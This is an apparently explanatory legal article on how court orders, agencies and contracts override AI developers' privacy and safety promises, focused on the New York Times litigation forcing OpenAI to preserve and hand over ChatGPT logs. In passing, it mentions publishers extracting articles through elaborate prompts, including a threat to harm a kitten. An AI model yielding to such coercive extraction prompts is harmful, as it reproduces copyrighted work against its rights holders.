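# How courts, regulators and contracts can override AI developers' voluntary safety and privacy commitments

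## What a voluntary commitment is and what kinds of law can displace it

AI developers such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, promise the public and their customers that they will delete conversations after a set time, keep them confidential, leave them out of training data for new models, bar certain uses of their models, and hold a model back if it proves dangerous. Such a promise about safety or privacy is a voluntary commitment when no law requires the company to make it. In 2025 and 2026, several of these promises came into conflict with courts, government agencies, a bankruptcy and defence contracts, mostly in the United States, and some were set aside.

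### Forms of commitment and who can enforce them

The loosest form of voluntary commitment is the public pledge. In July 2023, officials from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, affirmed eight principles at the White House without signing a contract. One of the commitments was to test their models for a list of risks. The law firm Kelley Drye argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023) that the pledges were still enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against a company that breaks its promises to consumers, whether it made them in a privacy policy, a blog post or a public forum, and the states have nearly identical powers. The firm conceded that words like "developing" and "prioritizing" left the companies some leeway.

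A published safety framework is more detailed, setting out which dangerous capabilities a developer will test for and what precautions it will take if it finds them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is an example. Outsiders have no contract to sue on, but the policy analyst Peter Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, points to negligence law as an indirect option. Courts deciding whether a company took reasonable care often look at what similar companies do, so skipping a precaution that most developers have adopted can count as evidence of negligence. A negligence claim is possible only after somebody has suffered harm.

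Privacy policies and terms of service are addressed to individual users. A privacy policy describes what a company does with personal data, and the FTC and the states can hold the company to that description. Terms of service form a contract with each user, which gives the user their own legal claim and limits the company's freedom to change the terms. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2007) drew this limit from *Douglas v. Talk America*, in which a federal appeals court held that a company cannot bind existing customers to new terms just by posting them online. The company needs their consent, which it cannot infer from continued use without proper notice.

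A usage policy, meaning a developer's rules on what its models may be used for, binds the customer rather than the developer. The developer enforces it, usually by refusing requests or cutting off access. A member of the public has no contractual means of making the developer enforce, for example, its ban on mass surveillance.

The last form is a clause that a developer negotiates into a contract with one customer. It is the firmest form on paper, but it binds only the signatories and is harder to enforce when the customer is a government. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, explains that a US federal contractor in a dispute typically has to keep performing and seek a remedy later, usually money. Under the flexible "other transaction" agreements that the military reportedly uses for many AI deals, the only dispute procedure is whatever the two sides wrote down. She argues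 that enforcement in practice depends on the technical controls the vendor still has once the model is running inside a government system.

### Override, breach, retreat and carve-out

An override is an outside legal or contractual force that stops a company from keeping a commitment or penalises it for doing so. The rough test is whether the company would have kept the commitment without that force.

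A company breaches a commitment when it is free to keep it but does not. The FTC has brought many such cases against firms that falsely claimed to comply with the old US-EU programmes for transferring personal data.

A developer retreats from a commitment when it chooses to abandon it. After employees protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, Google announced that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It dropped that commitment in 2025 without any order from a court or agency, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. As Wildeford complains, companies can withdraw like this whenever they want and face few immediate repercussions. They have less freedom to change their commitments about data they already hold. FTC staff warned in February 2024 that quietly and retroactively loosening a privacy policy may be unfair or deceptive. They cited the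 agency's case two decades earlier against Gateway Learning, which sold "Hooked on Phonics" and had changed its policy to let it share customers' data without telling them or getting their consent.

A carve-out is an exception written into a promise, such as "unless we are legally required to retain it". When the exception applies, the company can use it without breaking the promise. In *Peskoff v. Faber*, a witness, Levine, had signed a confidentiality agreement that allowed disclosure "when required by law". The court held that a subpoena, a legal command to testify or hand over records, was enough to trigger the exception, so Levine could comply without breaching the agreement.

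It can be hard to tell whether a court has overridden a commitment or applied a carve-out already in it, as OpenAI's deletion promise shows. When a personal ChatGPT user deletes a chat, OpenAI promises to erase it from its systems within 30 days, unless it must keep it "for legal or security reasons". Its promises for most of its business products include a similar exception. In May 2025, in the copyright suits brought by The New York Times and others, *In re OpenAI* (2025), Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". In *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, wrote that the plaintiffs' demand "fundamentally conflicts with the privacy commitments we have made to our users". District Judge Sidney Stein, who reviewed the order, saw no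 such conflict. He suggested that the user agreement already allowed OpenAI to retain data as part of a legal process, according to an Ars Technica report reproduced in beSpacific's *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*.

On the wording, Stein has the better of the argument. OpenAI had told its users that legal duties came first, so keeping the chats broke no promise. But it would have gone on deleting them if the judge had not intervened, and that makes the order an override as well. The carve-out decides whether users have a claim against OpenAI. It does nothing to give them the deletion they were counting on, and for over four months they did not get it. (OpenAI's resistance is imperfect evidence of its devotion to privacy, since a defendant also has reasons of its own not to store material that the other side might use.)

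A developer can also write exceptions into a commitment that apply even when no law overrides it. OpenAI also reserves the right to keep deleted data for security, to address fraud and abuse, and for financial record-keeping, according to policy text preserved by ConductAtlas, an archive of online terms. Some of those grounds let OpenAI decide whether to keep the data. Legal exceptions also apply to commitments other than deletion. OpenAI (2026) promises not to attempt to re-identify records that have had names and other identifying details removed "unless required by law".

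FindLaw's *Countering the Excessive Subpoena for Scholarly Research* noted that exceptions like these both help and hurt researchers who promise confidentiality to their sources. An exception warns the source and strengthens the researcher's defence if disclosure comes, but it also lets the party demanding the data argue that everyone foresaw disclosure. Stein made much the same argument in answering OpenAI.

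### Four ways an override works

The first way is to make a company keep data it promised to delete. This usually happens through a litigation hold, the duty to stop routinely deleting material that may be evidence in a lawsuit. A judge can order one, as Wang did, but the duty often arises without an order. A party must suspend routine destruction once it "reasonably anticipates litigation", according to the standard from New York's *Zubulake* cases quoted in *Deciding Whether to Institute a Litigation Hold* (Lipton and McGurk, 2013). A letter threatening to sue can be enough. *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (Federal Judicial Center, 2015) explains that a court may impose sanctions if a company should have preserved material but failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and the lost material cannot be restored or replaced. A company that keeps deleting data on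 an automatic 30-day schedule therefore risks sanctions once it reasonably anticipates a lawsuit. However, *Managing Discovery of Electronic Information*, a pocket guide for federal judges, advises that preservation should be reasonable and proportional to the case.

Courts and investigators can also make a company reveal what it promised to keep private. In a US lawsuit this happens mainly in discovery, the stage in which each side must hand relevant material to the other. People and companies outside the suit receive subpoenas instead. Under *Rule 45* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the court clerk gives out subpoenas signed but otherwise blank, and a lawyer authorised to practise in the court may issue one without the clerk. A company can therefore receive a binding demand for records without a judge having reviewed the demand. A warrant is harder to get because police or prosecutors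 must first persuade a judge that there is probable cause, roughly a good reason to expect that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. For stored communications, the federal Stored Communications Act of 1986 determines whether the government needs a warrant or something less, such as a subpoena, depending on the category of data. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes these requirements in its discussion of chatbot records.

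A judge can keep material produced in discovery from becoming public by issuing a protective order, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. A user's conversation still leaves the company, but it goes only to a group of lawyers and experts who face penalties for misusing it.

A third kind of override forbids a company to supply what it promised. A government can block access to a model even after the developer has sold a year's access and judged the model fit for release under its own safety rules. One tool is the is-informed letter, in which the US Commerce Department tells a single company that it needs an export licence for named items. Customers who lose access may have no remedy. A provision of the American commercial code, quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Business Disruption and Commercial Contracts (Part 3)*, excuses a seller who fails to deliver because it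 complied in good faith with a government order, "whether or not it later proves to be invalid". The provision covers sales of goods, and access to a model on the developer's own servers looks more like a service, so it applies at best by analogy. A careful developer would therefore write the excuse into its contract.

The last way leaves the company free to keep its promise but penalizes it for doing so. A customer can insist on an all-lawful-uses clause, which lets it use a model for anything the law permits, whatever the developer's usage policy says. The developer can decline and lose the business. A government can impose further penalties. In January 2026, as Tillipman recounts, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to put such language into its AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic would not give up its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.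 On 27 February the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security systems, which can shut the supplier out of defence work. A company that gives in to this sort of pressure has formally changed its own policy, which makes it hard to distinguish an overridden commitment from an abandoned one.

### Why a private promise yields to a court order

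*Gotham Holdings, LP v. Health Grades, Inc.* (2009), a case unrelated to AI, shows why a promise of confidentiality may not keep documents from an outsider. Health Grades and Hewitt Associates had gone to arbitration and agreed to keep it confidential. Gotham Holdings, which was in a separate lawsuit with Health Grades, subpoenaed Hewitt for the documents. Chief Judge Frank Easterbrook ordered their release because the agreement made an exception for subpoenas. He added that the result would have been the same without the exception, because "Contracts bind only the parties." Two companies cannot agree that a stranger loses its right to evidence, he reasoned, any more than they could agree that the stranger will pay their arbitrator's fees.

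The same reasoning applies to a chatbot's terms of service. The New York Times never agreed to OpenAI's deletion schedule, so the schedule could not limit whatever right the newspaper had to evidence. Otherwise, any company expecting a lawsuit could justify destroying evidence by promising its customers to delete it.

Laws can constrain a court in ways that a promise cannot. Easterbrook listed trade secrets, privileges (such as the one between lawyer and client) and statutes requiring confidentiality as things a court must respect. The Stored Communications Act may be such a statute for AI. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* predicts that courts will probably refuse to let civil litigants subpoena chat logs from AI providers, and will require the user's consent or a criminal warrant. That would not necessarily help users when the provider is the defendant, as OpenAI is in the copyright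 suits. Citing privacy law does not always work either. Wang's order applied even to data that, in OpenAI's words, "numerous privacy laws and regulations" might require it to delete.

A company that receives a subpoena for documents can serve a written objection within 14 days or by the compliance date, whichever comes first. The other side must then ask a judge to compel production, so a judge reviews a demand that only a lawyer had signed. The company can also seek a protective order or ask the court to quash (cancel) or narrow the subpoena. The judge must quash or narrow it if it imposes an undue burden, or if it calls for privileged material and no exception or waiver applies. If the company ignores the subpoena, the court may hold it in contempt.

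Court orders are hard to overturn on appeal. *OpenAI must continue retaining ChatGPT conversation logs, US judge affirms* (Rubenfeld and Whitford, 2025) reported that Stein upheld Wang's order because OpenAI had not met the high bar for overturning it. An appeal also does not automatically suspend an order. The trial court in the Health Grades case paused disclosure while the company appealed, but OpenAI had to keep storing chats while it challenged the order.

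The developer can also tell its users about the order, unless the order or another law forbids that. Wang's two-page order contained no secrecy requirement, and OpenAI published its account about three weeks later. The notice could not restore the 30-day deletion, but customers could learn from it what the order did not cover. The order did not apply to ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, the versions for large organisations and for education, or to data sent under zero data retention, an arrangement in which OpenAI does not store a business customer's prompts or the model's answers.

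## The order that stopped OpenAI deleting ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft on 27 December 2023. Other publishers followed, including the Daily News, Ziff Davis and the Center for Investigative Reporting (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). The publishers complain that OpenAI copied their articles to train its models, and that ChatGPT reproduces those articles for users who would otherwise have to visit the publisher's site or pay for a subscription. Any evidence for the second complaint is mostly in OpenAI's output logs, which record what users typed and what ChatGPT answered. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of these conversations, but it was continually deleting some of them because it had promised its users that it would.

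### What OpenAI had promised

OpenAI saves personal users' chats by default so that they can return to them. Users who do not want this can delete a chat, delete their whole account, or open a "Temporary Chat", which disappears when closed. OpenAI promises deletion within 30 days in each case, and its notice to customers describes a deleted chat as "scheduled for permanent deletion from OpenAI systems" within that time. For businesses that build products on its models through its application programming interface (API), OpenAI promises to remove prompts and answers from its logs automatically after 30 days, "unless we are legally required to retain them".

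In its June 2025 objection to the preservation order, OpenAI called its commitments to API customers "ironclad". A footnote on the same page quoted the exception for legal requirements.

The publishers had known about the deletions for some time. In January 2024 the Times told OpenAI in a letter that the company was obliged to preserve ChatGPT's output. OpenAI replied on 29 February that keeping all inputs and outputs indefinitely would be "inappropriate, overly burdensome, not proportional, and not feasible". According to OpenAI, the Times never answered and raised no objection until December. The publishers have since cited an email that the Times sent OpenAI five days after that reply, so OpenAI may have overstated the Times's silence.

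### From a refusal to an order

On 13 January 2025 the Times and the Daily News asked the court to order OpenAI to preserve all of its output logs. Wang, the magistrate judge handling discovery, heard both sides on 22 January and refused what she called "wholesale preservation". But she wanted to know whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete, and she asked its lawyers "why you can't, as opposed to why you would not". They said OpenAI was reluctant to accept a "carte blanche, preserve everything request" and cited users' wishes and privacy laws. Wang later wrote that they had not answered her question.

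The publishers tried again on 12 May. In a letter to the court they accused OpenAI of deleting large batches of chats in response to events in the lawsuit. Wang ordered OpenAI to stop deleting the next day, before it had replied to the accusation. Wang's *Order* of 13 May 2025 gives two reasons for the change of mind. OpenAI still had not said whether it would set aside the chats marked for deletion without a court order. And the January discussion had concentrated on the billions of conversations OpenAI keeps, while the publishers' letter suggested that the number it deleted was significant too. (OpenAI had told her only that a "fraction" of personal users' chats had not been retained. She noted that it did not elaborate on the word.)

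In a letter dated 14 May 2025, OpenAI asked her to reconsider. It said it deleted conversations only in line with its longstanding practices. Under the order, it said, it could no longer honour a user's attempt to delete, for example, a chat about "a family member's health condition or immigration status". OpenAI added that it was already taking the steps it could to comply.

On 16 May, Wang refused to reconsider her order. A party seeking reconsideration has to point to facts or law that the judge overlooked, and in her second *Order* (2025), Wang found that OpenAI had not done so, but she left it free to ask again. She also wrote that two questions were still open: whether the deleted chats differed from the ones OpenAI kept, and whether saving them was proportional to the needs of the case. She had therefore stopped the deletion before deciding whether the publishers needed the deleted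 chats.

OpenAI proposed drawing two anonymised random samples, one from the chats it ordinarily keeps and one from those chats plus the ones it would otherwise have deleted. If the publishers' articles turned up more often in the second sample, deletion was distorting the evidence. The publishers rejected the proposal, but at a hearing on 27 May Wang endorsed it and told the two sides to pursue it. She would not lift the order in the meantime. Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reports that she said the order was "not forever" and repeated that users' data would not become public.

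OpenAI then took its objection to Stein, the district judge, who could set aside the order only if it was clearly erroneous or contrary to law. Stein heard argument on 26 June and rejected the objection the same day in a short written order "for the reasons set forth on the record today", as quoted in MLex's *US judge declines OpenAI's request to lift chat preservation order* (2025).

### How the judges answered the privacy argument

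OpenAI made its fullest privacy argument in a brief of 23 May 2025. It argued that users own their conversations and that choosing to delete one is "a fundamental expression of their privacy rights". It noted that people use ChatGPT for household budgets, wedding vows and business plans. It compared the publishers' demand to banning all Gmail users from deleting any email because a few emails might contain a copied article. OpenAI said it knew of no earlier order like this one.

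Part of Wang's answer was that storing a chat is different from disclosing it, which is why she asked about anonymising the data and gave an assurance that it would stay out of public view. That should reassure users who fear their chats will be published, but it does less for those who wanted their chats deleted, because stored chats can be stolen or later demanded by someone else.

Both judges justified requiring OpenAI to keep everyone's deleted chats with a guess about why people delete them. Stein also said the user agreement already allowed OpenAI to keep chats for a legal process, but that does not show that a court should require it to keep everyone's.

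Wang had made this guess in January. She imagined a user who finds a way to read Times articles through ChatGPT without paying, hears about the lawsuit, and asks OpenAI to delete everything. "I mean, isn't that directly the problem?" she said. She was concerned about sampling. Both sides accepted that they would have to study a sample, because nobody can read tens of billions of conversations. If users who get articles this way delete more chats than others do, a sample of the surviving chats will understate how often ChatGPT reproduces articles, and a bigger sample will not correct the error. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that Stein agreed, calling it a "permissible inference" that some percentage of users would want to delete data because they may be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

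OpenAI replied that the publishers had not identified a single real user who had done this, and had conceded that it was hard to get their articles out of ChatGPT at all. OpenAI wrote that the publishers' examples had taken elaborate prompting, including a threat to murder a kitten unless the model completed an article word for word. The publishers' own estimate implied that at most 0.006% of the conversations would be relevant to their claims.

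OpenAI was right that there was little evidence, but Stein only had to find that Wang could reasonably suspect some users of deleting conversations to hide what they had done. The percentage also represents a large number of conversations. OpenAI said it stored over 60 billion, and 0.006% of that is more than 3.6 million.

The inference fits the API badly, because API customers cannot pick out individual logs for deletion and so could not use deletion to hide anything. OpenAI made this point, but Wang kept the API under the order. A different argument for her decision is that OpenAI's API logs all expire after 30 days, so without an order the publishers would soon have had none to sample. For ChatGPT, OpenAI could still offer them billions of surviving conversations. The publishers may not have had any real use for the API logs, though. OpenAI said they had never explained why a software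 developer would use the API to read the news.

A federal court in California had been more sympathetic to TikTok in a similar position. As OpenAI described *Griffith v. TikTok* (2024), the court declined to sanction the company for keeping its two-week deletion schedule during a lawsuit. It considered the storage costs, which ran to millions of dollars, the privacy concerns, and TikTok's offer of sampled data. Unlike Wang, who was deciding whether to allow further deletions, that court was deciding whether to punish past ones.

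Users had almost no say in the case. Spark Innovations, a company that used ChatGPT, asked to join to protect its trade secrets, but Wang denied the request on procedural grounds. She also rejected a request from a user named Hunt, writing that his questions would "unduly delay the resolution of the legal questions actually at issue", according to *Judge denies creating "mass surveillance program" harming all ChatGPT users*. That left OpenAI, a defendant with its own interest in the outcome, to argue on behalf of hundreds of millions of people.

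The public still does not know whether the judges guessed right. OpenAI carried out a sampling exercise, and the publishers described the result in a July 2026 court filing, but that passage is blacked out in the public version.

### Who was covered

Wang's order of 13 May had no exceptions for particular products, but at the hearing two weeks later she clarified that it did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise. The table summarises OpenAI's public notice, which told customers how the order affected them.

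| Service | OpenAI's promise | Covered by the order? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Deleted chats go within 30 days, unless OpenAI must keep them for legal or security reasons | Yes |
| ChatGPT Team | Deleted or unsaved chats go within 30 days, unless the law requires OpenAI to keep them | Yes |
| Ordinary API | Prompts and answers leave the logs after 30 days, with the same legal exception | Yes |
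| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | The customer's administrators decide how long to keep chats; deleted chats go within 30 days, with the same legal exception | No |
| API with zero data retention | OpenAI never logs prompts or answers | No |

The order covered Team customers' chats but not Enterprise customers', even though both groups had the same legal exception, so the wording of the promises does not explain the difference. One possible explanation is that a party to a lawsuit generally has to produce only what it possesses or controls, and the publishers complain that OpenAI told them it does not have "possession, custody, or control" of Enterprise logs. For customers with zero data retention, OpenAI had no logs to preserve.

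According to OpenAI, the Times itself became a customer in June 2023 under an agreement that stopped OpenAI from logging or retaining some of its conversations. People on personal plans had no such agreement.

In practice, the order also narrowed to cover only what OpenAI had managed to preserve. OpenAI told Wang that preserving everything for every user and product would require months of engineering to rebuild core parts of its data systems. By early June it was saving text prompts and answers from personal ChatGPT accounts and the API. OpenAI told Stein that Wang had clarified that the order required nothing more.

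### What stayed in storage

The two sides negotiated an end to the order. On 9 October 2025 they filed a *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) with the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, and the court approved it. OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted conversations ended as of 26 September, and it could return to its 30-day deletion schedule.

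OpenAI agreed to go on preserving the chats it had already set aside, and the stipulation gives no date for destroying them. In an update to its notice on 22 October, OpenAI described them as "limited historical April–September 2025 user data". The order dates from May, but April chats are probably included because OpenAI holds deleted conversations for up to 30 days and still had some from April when the order arrived. Only a small, audited legal and security team can access the data, and only to meet legal obligations. OpenAI also said that it would not hand the data to the Times or the court "at this time". If someone in Chicago deleted a chat in June 2025, OpenAI is therefore keeping it indefinitely instead of for the promised 30 days, even though the order has ended.

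The stipulation released OpenAI from keeping data from requests originating in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan), from the law firm Duane Morris, attributes this exclusion to privacy compliance. In May, Wang had ordered OpenAI to preserve data even where privacy laws might require deletion. The exclusion came from an agreement between the parties and does not mean that she had changed her view of the law. By then, OpenAI had already held European users' deleted chats for months.

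OpenAI agreed to keep saving the output logs of a smaller group of accounts, wherever their users lived. These were accounts associated with nearly 90 website domains on a list the publishers provided. Most have names that sound like news sites. The list includes the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald and the social network Parler. This arrangement is close to OpenAI's offer in May to preserve the chats of particular accounts if the publishers could identify any that mattered.

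The stipulation ended the obligation in Wang's order but not OpenAI's general duty to preserve evidence. It stated that it did not modify either side's obligations under Rule 37(e), the federal rule on lost electronic evidence. OpenAI could therefore resume deletion and still face a claim that it should have kept particular chats.

### The allegation that OpenAI kept deleting

On 9 July 2026 the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI. Their motion alleges that OpenAI had been destroying evidence since the Times sued and continued after Wang told it to stop (News Plaintiffs, 2026). OpenAI had described itself as forced to ignore its users' wishes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Ian Crosby, the lead lawyer for the Times, accused OpenAI of having "lied" to the publishers, the public and the court.

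The publishers allege that before the order, OpenAI destroyed virtually all of its API logs, along with billions of chats that users had deleted or had chosen not to save. They say that in that period it also compressed ChatGPT logs on at least 24 occasions, tens of billions in total, which made them unsearchable. OpenAI could still recover compressed logs with effort, since one of its engineers later estimated what it would cost to retrieve and decompress millions of conversations.

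OpenAI does not deny deleting chats at its users' request or letting API logs expire. It had promised to do both, and it told the Times so in February 2024. The parties disagree about whether it could continue after the Times sued. The publishers argue that the lawsuit required OpenAI to begin a litigation hold, 17 months before Wang's order. If they are right, OpenAI's exception for legal requirements already applied, and deleting chats as it had promised users violated its duty to the court.

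The claim that OpenAI disobeyed the order is more serious. It rests partly on a sample of 20 million conversations that OpenAI later had to hand over. The publishers allege that over a million of the chats selected for the sample, about 5%, were missing because OpenAI had kept deleting chats while the order was in force, and that OpenAI substituted others. The date of each deletion matters because the order did not cover chats that users deleted after 26 September 2025, although the general duty to preserve evidence might have. The publishers say OpenAI replaced a further 731,402 chats because of a "processing error". The two figures add up to rather less than the "over two million" replacements they claim elsewhere in the motion.

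The publishers also rely on the testimony of Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee who gave the court five sworn declarations and then a second deposition in April 2026. They say OpenAI considered complying, decided that it would be hard, "and thus took no steps to do so". Monaco's words are blacked out in the public version, so readers cannot check this account against them.

The claim of "no steps" is hard to believe, because the stipulation that the publishers agreed to in October 2025 refers to "segregated data tables that OpenAI created in response to the Preservation Order". It is more plausible that OpenAI saved many chats but missed some. OpenAI had told the court in May 2025 that it was provisionally retaining "certain" ChatGPT conversations and that complete coverage would take months. Wang evidently had doubts too, since at a hearing in February 2026 she referred to an "ongoing issue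 about how and whether my May 13 order was complied with".

In January 2025 OpenAI said that it had no existing technology for preserving only the conversations that referred to the publishers' articles. The publishers now allege that this was false. They say that by June 2023 OpenAI had collected 78 million ChatGPT conversations, with personal details removed, for an internal project called Giraffe, and had built tools to search them. If OpenAI could have picked out the relevant chats, it could have saved only those, and its users might have kept the 30-day deletion it had promised them.

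The publishers overstate part of this. They say Monaco's declarations failed to mention that OpenAI could search its most recent 30 days of chats, but OpenAI's May 2025 brief cites his declaration for that ability and explains that OpenAI had run simple text searches, a few sentences long, over those 30 days. Searching 78 million prepared conversations is also much easier than searching 60 billion. Still, OpenAI told the court that a search tool for its logs would have to be designed from scratch, which would be misleading if the publishers describe Giraffe correctly.

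The publishers want the court to treat it as established that ChatGPT's logs contain "substantial and systematic" use of their articles, and to stop OpenAI from arguing otherwise. They also ask the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations, tell the jury that OpenAI deleted billions of logs, and make OpenAI pay their legal costs. Their chances depend partly on whether the court is considering deletions that violated an order. When evidence is lost without any order in place, Rule 37(e) allows the harshest penalties, such as telling a jury to assume that the lost material was unfavourable, only if a party meant to deprive its opponent of it. According to the cases the publishers cite, a party that disobeys an order can face severe sanctions for mere negligence. Wang's order therefore made it much riskier for OpenAI to keep deleting chats as it had promised.

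In mid-August 2026, OpenAI responded to the sanctions motion by accusing the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and of seeking an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). It said it had spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" on one of the largest productions of evidence in American litigation. It also argued that the publishers had based their request on routine discovery practices and a mischaracterisation of events, according to Mealey's' *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). OpenAI had already told Stein in June 2025 that it "did not 'destroy' any data" and had deleted nothing in response to the lawsuit. That denial covered the period before Wang's order and the first three weeks after it, when the publishers had not yet accused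 OpenAI of disobeying her. No ruling on the sanctions motion appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

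## The order to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations

While OpenAI was fighting the order to stop deleting chats, the publishers were asking to read some of the chats it had kept. Wang had assured users that their data would not become public, but the publishers' lawyers and experts could still see it. OpenAI's privacy policy allowed for this. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025) pointed out that the policy, like most companies' policies, warns users that OpenAI may share personal information to comply with legal obligations. The two sides were arguing about how much a court should make OpenAI reveal under that exception.

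### From 1.4 billion conversations to 20 million

In May 2024 the publishers asked OpenAI for chat logs "related to" their content. OpenAI replied that it could not readily search for them because it would first have to decompress billions of stored conversations, so the two sides agreed to study a sample.

According to an objection OpenAI filed with Stein on 24 November (OpenAI, 2025), the publishers proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025, and OpenAI offered up to 20 million in June. The publishers asked the court for 120 million in July but eventually accepted 20 million, reserving the right to seek more. In August they picked nearly 20 million conversations from a list OpenAI had given them, and OpenAI began retrieving and de-identifying them, which means removing names and other identifying details.

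The conversations date from December 2022 to November 2024. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reported that the sample excluded API customers and users of ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Business (formerly Team). The law firm Anderson Kill adds that it also excluded temporary and deleted chats. The sample therefore consisted of conversations that people on personal plans had left in their history, and did not include the chats that Wang had stopped OpenAI from deleting in 2025.

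OpenAI and the publishers had agreed on 20 million conversations, but not on how many of them the publishers would get to read. On 14 October 2025 the publishers asked OpenAI to commit to producing all of them. OpenAI refused and offered to pick out the relevant ones. The next day the publishers asked Wang to compel production and accused OpenAI of reneging on a deal. OpenAI answered that it had offered the 20 million only as a pool to search. Wang sided with the publishers in an order dated 7 November, which reached the parties on 10 November.

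She refused to reconsider on 3 December. In a footnote she asked why OpenAI had spent time and money de-identifying the whole sample if it had never intended to hand it over. She wrote that OpenAI had either changed its mind or done the work as a tactic, and that neither reflected well on it. OpenAI had a reasonable answer, since it always de-identifies customers' conversations before analysing their content. It had de-identified a million messages for a study of how people use ChatGPT, even though none of the researchers was allowed to read them.

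### Whether the other 99.99% mattered

In US discovery, a party can obtain material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. To judge proportionality, a court weighs how useful the material is likely to be against the burden of producing it. OpenAI argued that the burden fell on millions of ChatGPT users who had no part in the lawsuit, and that almost none of their conversations would be useful.

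OpenAI again relied on the publishers' own estimate that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations were relevant, or 200 to 1,200 in a sample of 20 million. The publishers had used the estimate in July to justify a large sample, since rare events are hard to measure in a small one. OpenAI now used it to argue that more than 99.99% of the sample was irrelevant.

The publishers later claimed that 14% to 24% of conversations were relevant, citing OpenAI's usage study, which had put that share in the category "Seeking Information". OpenAI (2025) replied in a letter of 14 November that this category includes questions about how to poach an egg.

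On 30 October, OpenAI had proposed instead to search the sample for keywords and for runs of words that matched the publishers' articles, and to hand over the conversations it found. For the rest, the two sides would use classifiers, which automatically sort conversations by topic without anyone reading them. Wang had told the parties in May to use classifiers for the API logs to avoid privacy problems. The publishers objected that negotiating search terms would expose their lawyers' thinking. This objection was weak because both sides had been negotiating search terms for other evidence in the same case.

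OpenAI also compared the demand to a search of people's email. It wrote that no court would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages, even under a protective order. The comparison fits what users type, which can be as private as any email, but it fits ChatGPT's answers less well. Google does not write its customers' emails, whereas OpenAI's product generated the answers in every conversation in the sample, and the publishers were suing over what it generated.

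Wang's main reply was that the other conversations were relevant too. OpenAI's defence is fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. One factor is whether the copying harms the market for the original. Part of OpenAI's argument is that people mostly use ChatGPT for things unrelated to news articles. Conversations on other subjects are evidence for that argument, and Wang held that the publishers were entitled to examine them. OpenAI's classifiers could have measured how often people use ChatGPT this way, but the publishers would then have had to trust the defendant's labels on a disputed question, a point Wang did not make. OpenAI (2025) told Stein in its updated brief of 10 December that neither of Wang's orders mentioned its alternative.

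On privacy, Wang accepted that users' interests were "sincere" but found that production would burden them minimally. She relied on three safeguards:

- The parties had cut the conversations subject to discovery from tens of billions to 20 million.
- OpenAI was removing identifying details.
- The protective order already in place would cover the conversations.

OpenAI called the first of these "cold comfort" to the people whose chats were in the 20 million. It cited *SEC v. Rajaratnam* (2010) against the protective order. In that case, a federal appeals court stopped the disclosure of thousands of wiretapped phone calls because the trial judge had not limited it to relevant calls. The appeals court also found a protective order insufficient, since it would not prevent the other side from listening to the calls. In *Nichols v. Noom* (2021), a judge in Wang's district had ordered the parties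 to use search terms before anyone handed over users' chats with a weight-loss coaching app. Wang found that case different because she considered all of the ChatGPT logs relevant.

OpenAI's best point about fairness was that Wang had refused to make the Times hand over 82,150 logs of its own use of OpenAI's models. The Times had argued that producing them would be disproportionate and had invoked reporters' privilege, which protects journalists' confidential material. That privilege may explain some of the difference in treatment, but ordinary users also discuss confidential and privileged matters with ChatGPT, and none of them was in court to object.

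Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. He wrote that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the logs' relevance, as quoted in MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that he pointed to the same three safeguards. He also noted that OpenAI had found no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome form of discovery. Since he could overturn Wang's orders only for a clear error or a mistake of law, he did not have to decide whether OpenAI's search would have been better.

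He distinguished *Rajaratnam* because it involved secret and possibly illegal recordings. The law firm Pearl Cohen quotes him as writing that ChatGPT users had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI, which weakened their privacy interest. This is the most worrying part of the ruling for users, because the same could be true of nearly everything people store with an online service, including their Gmail.

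### Why OpenAI said the Claude case was no precedent

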